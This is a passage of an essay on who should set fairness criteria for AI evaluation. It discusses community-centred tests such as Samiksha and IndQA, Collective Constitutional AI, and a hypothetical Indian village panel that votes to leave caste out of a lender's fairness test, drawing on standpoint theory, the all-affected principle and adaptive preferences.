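For an earlier project, *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. They found that image models failed to produce some cultural subjects, used dominant cultures as the default and repeated old clichés. The researchers chose which images to show, so they call the study community-centred rather than participatory. In the later workshops, participants could change prompts and generate new images themselves.

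Thick evaluation is slow, and its results don't give a simple pass or fail. Another group might reach different conclusions about the same pictures, and a developer can't hold a workshop in every district each time it updates a model. Thick evaluation works better for discovering what to measure. If several groups object to the missing beaches, a tester can count beaches in the next thousand images, though people would still have to judge the images' connotations.

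### When a laboratory commissions the test

Developers can also pay experts to write a test. In November 2025, OpenAI released IndQA, which has 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian specialists, including journalists, linguists, scholars and artists, who wrote the questions, ideal answers and marking criteria. A model grades responses against those criteria.

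This approach solves a problem that Samiksha could not. A historian can say which facts a good answer must contain, so the judge can check for them instead of relying on its own standard of quality. The ministry's cultural test also uses a marking rubric, but its judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was one of the five models being tested.

Experts influenced the questions in IndQA, but OpenAI decided the test's purpose. It chose the subjects and kept only questions that its own strongest models mostly failed. That leaves room to measure progress, but it makes comparisons with other companies' models unreliable, because OpenAI didn't filter the questions against those models. IndQA measures knowledge and reasoning about culture, so a chatbot could do well on it and still give a frightened patient an answer she can't use.

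Experts and users can evaluate different aspects of a model. For a health chatbot, doctors could rate accuracy and safety while patients rate clarity and helpfulness. Civil-society groups could then say whether the ratings missed anything they care about.

### Where local criteria can enter a general-purpose model

Even a good local test has limited influence when the same model serves Hyderabad, Córdoba and Chicago. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how much communities can shape a model meant for almost everyone. A few large companies control these models and have little reason to share decisions about them. People also find it hard to give useful advice about a system with no particular purpose. For example, a teacher can more easily explain what would go wrong with a tutoring program in her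 classroom than say whether an AI should value respect above clarity.

Suresh and colleagues propose three layers, named after parts of a building:

| Layer | What it contains | Example in health care |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The general-purpose model | A model that turns speech into text in many languages |
| Subfloor | Shared data, rules and tests for one field | Patient groups pool recordings of accents and dialects, improve the model and check for known medical biases |
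| Surface | One particular use | A clinic and its patients decide whether to record appointments |

Most local criteria would be added at the two upper layers. Samiksha fits the middle layer because many health organisations could share its questions, and each clinic could add questions of its own. Suresh and colleagues' examples are hypothetical, but they are based on real organisations and discussions with experts.

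The proposal gives communities decisions they can realistically make, including not to use AI. But faults in the foundation carry over to the upper layers. A clinic's instructions won't fix a model that learned almost nothing about Malayalam. The middle layer also needs staff and money, and the civil-society groups in India had little time even for interviews. Without funding, the companies could keep the important decisions while charities repaired the results unpaid.

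### Whether a test has changed a model

A benchmark helps the people who built it only if someone acts on the results. The papers on Samiksha, HESEIA, LACES and SHADES report how models performed but not what developers did afterwards. Qadri and colleagues, who work for a company that makes image models, leave for future work the question of how to use thick evaluations to shape those models. Companies rarely disclose which tests influenced a model's training, so one of these tests could have led to changes without outsiders knowing.

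Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project offers clearer evidence that developers can use public opinion. Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights that came from this research. So public input changed a released model, though it came from a vote on principles rather than a test of answers.

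Anthropic kept principles that had broad agreement and dropped divisive ones, such as those on whether an AI should put individual or collective good first. Different societies might well disagree on that question too, so a vote among Americans would have been a poor way to settle it for everyone.

Users can also influence which model an organisation chooses. A health charity can't retrain Llama, but it can give patients the model that people like them rated higher, and repeat the test before switching to a new one. Developers who want the charity's business would then have a reason to improve their models' answers in Kannada. A small charity has little influence on its own, but a state health service with millions of patients could require a minimum score in its contract.

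## The argument that affected communities should shape evaluation criteria

A health service that writes a minimum score into its contracts has to decide which test to use and what score is good enough. Many critics think that patients should take part in that decision, as borrowers should in a lender's. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Choosing a fairness criterion is partly a value judgement.
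2. The right choice depends on the society and on what the system is for.
3. Affected people know things about that context that experts lack, or have a right to a say, or both.
4. Current practice mostly leaves them out.
5. So they should help to choose the criterion.

The two reasons in premise 3 support different arrangements. If affected people should take part because of what they know, a tester must seek their advice and weigh it carefully, but may reject it where it is mistaken. If they have a right to a say, that supports giving them a vote or a veto, which they keep even when they are mistaken, just as a badly informed voter keeps the vote. Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise on the city's fraud detector but not stop it, which might satisfy someone who cared only about what its members knew.

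### A village votes on caste

Suppose a lender plans to score loan applications in an Indian village and lets the residents choose its fairness test. The lender draws a panel of 25 adults that matches the village in age, sex, occupation and caste. Twenty-one belong to the dominant castes, which own most of the land, and four are Dalits. After two days of discussion, the panel votes 21 to 4 for a test that compares men with women and leaves out caste. Some in the majority say that caste no longer matters, and others say that recording it would cause trouble.

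The system then produces these results among applicants who would repay:

| | Would repay | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 322 | 64% |
| Women | 500 | 322 | 64% |
| Dominant castes | 840 | 588 | 70% |
| Dalits | 160 | 56 | 35% |

The system passes the panel's test because men and women who would repay are equally likely to get a loan. But Dalits who would repay are half as likely to get one as their neighbours, and nobody will find out. This happens even though the panel was representative and nobody cheated in the vote.

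### Values and context

Mathematical results show that some fairness metrics conflict, but not which to prefer. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) treats fairness as a *construct*, something people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. A metric turns one understanding of the construct into numbers. Two people who agree that all good borrowers deserve the same chance of a loan may still disagree about how to measure it, and a statistician can help them. But if one cares about good borrowers' chances and the other about how reliably approved borrowers repay, they disagree about values. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about such values openly, because putting the argument in mathematical terms shuts out many of those affected.

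Premise 1 includes the word "partly" because some of the questions are factual. Whether a list of surnames correctly identifies Dalits is one of these, and a vote cannot change the answer. The panel's decision combined a value judgement with the factual claim that caste no longer matters, which the lender's own results contradict.

Someone could accept premise 1 and still leave the choice to experts in ethics. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, call this an *epistocratic* approach and compare it with democratic ones. Experts disagree about values too, but they have ways of handling their uncertainty. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a rule called *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which scores each option as

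Σ (probability that a moral view is right × value of the option on that view)

Suppose an ethicist thinks it 70% likely that comparing castes does slightly more harm than good (a value of −2) and 30% likely that it prevents a serious injustice (a value of +10). Comparing castes then has an expected value of 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 10 = 1.6, while leaving them out has a value of 0. She should recommend the comparison even though she thinks it is probably a small mistake. The expected-value calculation makes her reasoning clear, but a villager who disagrees with her about caste will probably also dispute the −2 and the +10.

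Premise 2 doesn't depend on relativism, since universalists can also use different tests in different places. It would be false only if a single criterion suited every society and every use.

### What affected people know

The claim that disadvantaged people have special knowledge comes from *standpoint theory*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* explains that feminist scholars such as Dorothy Smith, Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding adapted a Marxist idea about the working class to women and other groups with little power. In *Standpoint Matters*, Wylie uses the term "inversion thesis" for the theory's central insight that people at the bottom of a social order may know some things about it better than people at the top.

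The theory makes three claims. First, what people know depends partly on their social position, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* calls *situated knowledge*. Second, some disadvantaged positions give people an advantage in understanding particular subjects, especially the system that disadvantages them. Third, this advantage is not automatic, and people achieve it, often together, by comparing experiences and working out their causes.

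A Dalit farmer whom three lenders have refused may know that their agents never visit his side of the village, which a landowner whom every agent visits has no reason to notice. But the farmer might blame one rude agent until he talks to others and sees the pattern, and a landowner who listened to them could learn of it too. The farmer's experience and his reasons for paying attention make him more likely to notice such patterns, but they don't give him an advantage in understanding sampling error. In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, Walter and Mossner (2026) consider whether oppression can also bring an emotional advantage. For instance, anger might alert the farmer to an insult that others overlook.

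In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker explains why such knowledge often goes unused. She describes two ways of wronging people as knowers. *Testimonial injustice* occurs when prejudice makes a listener give someone too little credibility, as when the panel's majority dismisses a Dalit member's account of a refusal because Dalits "always complain". *Hermeneutical injustice* occurs when people can't make sense of their experience, or explain it to others, because society lacks the concepts for it. Fricker's best-known example is a woman who suffered sexual harassment before the term existed.

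*Equity Bias* (2026) extends both ideas to AI systems, which can give less weight to what marginalised people say or lack the concepts to interpret it. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists a related wrong, *contributory injustice*, in which people offer their own interpretation but others dismiss it or force it into the dominant framework. An expert might do this by treating the complaint "the agents never come to us" as a gap in approval rates, which leave out people who don't apply because no agent visits them.

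The panel's vote on caste carries little weight under the knowledge version of the argument. Supporters of that version can't simply appeal to the wisdom of crowds, which Steingrüber and Baum examine through *Condorcet's jury theorem*. Under the theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. With 25 voters, the majority is right about 85% of the time if each voter has a 60% chance of being right, but about 15% of the time if each has a 40% chance. The 21 panel members who have never suffered because of caste may well be closer to 40% when judging whether it affects lending. They also share a blind spot, so their judgements aren't independent.

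A lender that wanted knowledge would therefore listen most closely to the four Dalits and check what they said against its records. It would owe them a reasoned answer, but it would not have to do what they asked, since they could be right about the pattern and wrong about its cause. It would also have less reason to consult anyone if an audit could supply the same information, which supporters of participation may not like. Fricker's theory partly answers their concern, because ignoring people out of prejudice wrongs them even if the lender learns the facts elsewhere. The right this supports is to a fair hearing rather than a vote.

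### A right to a say

The rights version usually relies on the *all-affected principle*, that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The American political scientist Robert Dahl called it probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it might extend voting rights across national borders. A friend in Latin America had suggested to him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections. *The Right to AI* (2025) uses similar democratic reasoning to argue that citizens should have a say over AI systems, including those that shape access to loans.

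The principle needs an account of who is affected. A lender's fairness test could matter to borrowers, rejected applicants, people too discouraged to apply, savers whose deposits fund the loans, and shopkeepers whose customers need credit. In a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin showed that a decision's effects alone cannot settle who should vote on it, because whom it affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. To avoid this circularity, he included everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for many purposes means everyone in the world.

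*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but concludes that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of determining who should decide together. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* sets a stricter test for inclusion, based on people's essential interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives. An interest in getting a loan to start a business would plausibly qualify, but a landowner's annoyance at seeing caste on a form would not.

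Someone still has to decide who counts as affected, and the people included have not chosen who makes that decision. Steingrüber and Baum describe the more general problem that every democratic procedure needs rules before anyone can vote on the rules. The best response is to treat the first decision as provisional and let the people it excludes challenge it. People can also have different degrees of influence. Fung and Gray mention votes, a chance to speak, and a duty on decision-makers to consider people's interests. A lender could give a vote to villagers who need credit, hear from the shopkeepers, and consider savers' interests. A mistake about which group someone belongs to would then matter less.

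A sceptic might add that a private lender isn't a government, and customers who dislike its test can go elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum similarly argue that an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce its owner if the owner can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. By the same reasoning, the villagers' claim to a vote is weaker if several lenders compete for their business. It is stronger if all the lenders use the same scoring system, or if there is only one lender, even if the villagers could also borrow from a moneylender who charges several times as much.

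If votes count equally, the rights version seems to uphold the panel's decision, but equal votes may not suit this kind of panel. Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that giving each person one vote is reasonable in a parliament because it decides so many matters that people's stakes roughly balance out. In a body with a single purpose, such as a water board, stakes may not balance, and votes might have to reflect how much each person stands to gain or lose. The loan panel also has a single purpose. For the four Dalits to outvote the other 21, each of their votes would have to count more than five times as much as a neighbour's. That may not be excessive when they are the ones losing the loans, but there is no agreed measure of stakes, and Goodin expects people to exaggerate theirs if asked.

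Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss an alternative in which everyone gets the same total voting power and chooses where to use it. If the panel has six questions to settle, each member could have 60 points. If the four Dalit members put all their points on caste, they would have 240. The 21 other members would have 210 on that question if they spread their points evenly, and would lose. But if each of them moved two more points to caste, they would win with 252, and the Dalits would have nothing left for the other five questions. A veto for Dalits on whether to compare castes would protect them more reliably. All these schemes give affected people a say, so the principle alone doesn't settle which one the lender should use.

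### Whether the test measures fairness at all

Even a lender with no interest in democracy would have reason to consult the people it affects, because its test might not measure what the lender says it does. This is a question of *construct validity*, which Jacobs and Wallach divide into several aspects. *Content validity* concerns whether a measure covers everything it is supposed to measure and leaves out what is irrelevant. *Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measure.

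Jacobs and Wallach give an example from Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes. The system estimated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received within one assessment month. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit in May. Claimants paid this way could have explained the mistake.

American health programmes used the predicted cost of patients' care as a proxy for need when choosing whom to give extra help. Black patients had often cost less because they had less access to care, and in one model they made up only 18% of those selected. A few conversations with patients who couldn't get appointments might have raised doubts about the proxy.

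The village panel's test is valid evidence that the lender approves equal shares of men and women who would repay, but it doesn't establish that the lending is fair, because most ideas of fair lending in India also cover caste. An auditor could object to the lender calling its lending fair without overruling the panel.

Validity gives testers a reason to try out a criterion with the people it concerns before relying on it. Qadri and colleagues did this when they asked South Asians how to judge pictures of their own cultures. They justified the choice by the participants' "expertise and stakes". Expertise is a reason based on knowledge, while having a stake is closer to a claim of rights. But judging validity still involves some political questions. Jacobs and Wallach judge consequences by asking what world "we" wish to live in, and the villagers disagree about that.

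### Whether current practice leaves people out

Premise 4 has good support, since participants in the projects that Delgado and colleagues examined seldom had a say in the model or its thresholds. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a similar pattern in tests of language models. Anyone can publish a benchmark, but a few elite institutions create the most influential ones, and developers compete for high scores on them. Collecting data about other regions costs money and doesn't raise those scores, so companies have little reason to do it.

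Branford and Kraft use the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's distinction between *marginalisation*, which keeps people out of an activity, and *powerlessness*, in which they take part but have no authority over its terms. A company that pays more Indians to label answers under a rubric written in California can reduce their marginalisation without reducing their powerlessness. Branford and Kraft warn that even well-meant inclusion may admit communities only where their concerns fit the existing standards of success.

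They don't claim that anyone planned the exclusion. It results from many researchers choosing popular benchmarks, and each can give a sensible reason, such as allowing comparison with earlier work.

In countries with anti-discrimination laws, elected legislatures partly speak for affected people, which could be a defense of current practice. But legislators rarely specify a metric or a threshold, so companies and their consultants usually choose them. Communities can control the criteria themselves, as Masakhane's tests for African languages and the Māori speech recordings show, but these are among the exceptions.

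### Who speaks for a community

The lender might respond to the vote by appointing one person to speak for Dalits. It would probably choose someone educated, confident and used to dealing with officials, who might never have needed a small loan. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò uses the term *elite capture* for what happens when better-off members of a group gain control of benefits or attention meant for the whole group. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò points out that access to a room where important decisions are made is itself an advantage, and that people often owe it to earlier advantages. Deferring to whoever is in the room can therefore harm the group it is supposed to help.

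This counts against both versions of the argument, because the appointed representative may lack the experience that would make her advice valuable, and Dalits who didn't choose her have not exercised any right through her. But the lender's staff are even further from the people refused, so the decision shouldn't be left to them. It would be better to make representatives answerable. Dalit residents could elect and replace them, or the lender could choose them by lot from people it had turned down. The lender could also interview refused applicants at home to reach people who will never attend a meeting.

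Even an accountable group can neglect some of its members. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher from New Zealand, argued that special rights for cultural groups often strengthen the men who lead those groups, because much of a culture's control over women takes place at home, where outsiders seldom look. She wanted women, and young women in particular, to be fully represented when a state negotiates such rights, since older women sometimes help to enforce that control.

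Suppose the lender gives Dalits a veto and they elect four men to use it. The men might insist on comparing castes but see no need to compare Dalit women with Dalit men. The evaluation would still miss women who borrow in a male relative's name. Reserving two of the four seats for women would help, but both women might come from the larger of two Dalit castes. Each new seat can still leave a smaller group unrepresented, and a panel that gave every such group a veto might never agree on anything.

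The best reply is to supplement panel seats with other safeguards. Any borrower could have the right to request a comparison the panel had overlooked, and an auditor could look for groups with unusually high refusal rates, whether or not anyone had spoken for them. Some liberals have argued instead that people who dislike their group's rules should be free to leave. Okin answered that the women who most need to leave are often the least able to. A Dalit woman with no savings can't easily move to another village to find a fairer lender.

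### People who have adapted to injustice

Suppose one of the four Dalits had voted with the majority, saying that lenders have always treated people like her this way and that she has no complaint. Philosophers and economists call a preference *adaptive* when people have shaped it to fit limited options.

Sen gives the example of a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal. About 49% of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. A health service that relied on those answers would have given priority to the men. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum concludes that governments should secure a list of basic capabilities for everyone, including protection from discrimination by caste, regardless of what people have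 learned to expect.

Adaptation is a serious problem for the simplest version of the rights argument, which counts votes regardless of how people formed their views. It is less of a problem for standpoint theory, whose supporters expect people to reach a standpoint by talking with others and never claimed that oppression gives insight automatically. The woman on the panel may not have had the chance to have those conversations.

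But if experts can dismiss any vote they dislike as an adaptive preference, they never have to listen to anyone. The woman may have good reasons that she prefers not to give in front of her landlord. She may fear that the lender's agents will see her caste on a form, or think that a test would cause her trouble without changing anything. The philosopher Serene Khader argues that a suspected adaptive preference is a reason to deliberate with people rather than overrule them.

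The lender could change the conditions that might have produced the vote and then ask again. It could hold a secret ballot, show the panel the 70% and the 35%, promise that only an outside auditor would see anyone's caste, and let the Dalit members meet separately first. If the woman changed her mind, the first vote was a poor guide to what she wanted. If she didn't, the lender would have better reason to respect her view as her own, though it still couldn't treat her consent as the consent of every Dalit applicant.

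### The labour of taking part

A day labourer who spends two days on a panel loses two days' wages, while a salaried teacher loses little. Dalit members may also have to describe humiliating refusals to neighbours who doubt them. One of the wrongs listed in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* is *epistemic exploitation*, in which marginalised people bear too much of the work of explaining and informing. Birhane and colleagues add that everyone involved has to learn enough to question a system and make decisions about it, which can distort people's reasons for taking part.

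Better representation can increase this burden. If the village has 840 adults from dominant castes and 160 Dalits, a panel of 24 with 12 from each group would make a Dalit adult more than five times as likely to serve. If every lender, clinic and school held its own panel, the same people would soon be doing a lot of work to make other people's systems acceptable.

Sloane and colleagues' call for consent and pay applies to panels too, and the pay should at least replace lost wages. Lenders could share one panel, and experts could do the calculations so that members spend their time on questions only they can answer. Complaints that people have already made are another source of knowledge and require nothing more from them.

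The burden of taking part is a stronger objection to a duty to participate than to a right to participate, since citizens can have a vote without having to use it. The objection is harder to answer when the argument is based on communities' knowledge, because a lender that needs Dalits' knowledge depends on their taking part. If they stay away, the lender should not treat their silence as approval. Leaving them out also harms them. In the village example, Dalit repayers would have received 56 more loans if they had been approved at the same 70% rate as others.

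### When a criterion breaks the law or harms others

The Reserve Bank of India's 2003 fair practices code bars lenders from discriminating by sex, caste or religion. The panel asked the lender only not to check for caste discrimination, and the code may not expressly require that check. But a lender that doesn't check has little idea whether it is complying. The panel can't take over responsibility for compliance, so the lender would be wise to compare its treatment of different castes however the panel votes.

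A simple rule would let communities add to the legal requirements but not subtract from them. This works when the law protects the disadvantaged, as it does here, but the law can also block measures meant to help them. A Black neighbourhood association in the United States might want a lender to relax its cut-off for Black applicants to make up for past exclusion, and American credit law would probably forbid it. The association could still argue that the law is unjust and campaign to change it. A lender that broke the law on the association's advice would put itself and its borrowers at risk.

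A criterion can also harm people outside the community that chose it. The panel might ask the lender to favour families who have lived in the village for ten years, at the expense of migrants who work in the nearby brick kilns and have no seats on the panel. Under the all-affected principle, the migrants should have a say too, because the decision affects them as much as anyone. Goodin would leave decisions with local effects to local people and give those with wider effects to wider bodies. The panel could reasonably choose repayment dates to suit the harvest. It has a weaker claim to decide alone about caste if the lender uses the same system in hundreds of villages and will cite the result in all of them.

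### Whether a floor of rights solves the problem

Many people would respond to the panel's vote by protecting some rights that the panel cannot override. Goodin similarly holds that in democracies generally, majorities have limited authority and some matters should not be decided by vote. How much this protection achieves depends on which rights it covers.

| What the panel can't vote away | What it can still decide |
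|---|---|
| The lender may not refuse people because of their caste | The whole test, including whether to compare castes |
| The lender must also compare castes and publish the results | Which castes to compare, the metric, the threshold and any other groups |
| The lender must also use a fixed metric and threshold for caste | Which other groups to compare, and how |

A ban on discrimination alone would not solve the original problem, because the panel could still hide the evidence. A duty to compare castes and publish the results would reveal the 70% and 35% figures. The panel could still choose a threshold of 0.5, which the system would just pass, but Dalits would know what had happened and could challenge it. A fixed metric and threshold would prevent the panel from making that choice, and so remove its most important decision about caste.

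A floor does return part of the decision to outsiders, and its defenders should admit this. Under the knowledge version, this is not a great loss, because an outsider who knows how lenders hide discrimination can contribute that knowledge, and the villagers can still correct her about local castes. Steingrüber and Baum, who doubt that experts or the public should decide alone, mention an arrangement of this kind, in which people name the considerations that matter and experts add any they missed. In this case, the villagers would name sex and an auditor would add caste.

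The rights version requires a different answer, because the objection is to outsiders overruling the people affected. The panel's authority rests on the principle that all villagers have equal standing. A majority that conceals unequal treatment of the minority undermines that principle, so a rule against concealment protects the basis of the panel's authority. The rule also has some support within the village, since four members of the panel voted for the comparison.

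The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to limiting majorities this way. He points out that people disagree about rights as well as policy, and that judges who disagree also settle the matter by a vote, with far fewer voters. But he confines his argument to societies where most people take minority rights seriously. If a majority won't let anyone measure how a minority fares, there is some reason to doubt that it takes those rights seriously.

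Another option is to let any applicant, rather than the majority or an official, decide whether to compare castes. The applicant could require an independent auditor to do this, using information that other applicants gave in confidence. No outsider would have to think of the comparison first, and the panel couldn't block it. But it would depend on applicants' willingness to come forward. If only 20 Dalits who would repay told the auditor their caste, the margin of error on their approval rate would be about 21 percentage points, small enough to detect the 35-point gap in this village but not a 10-point gap.
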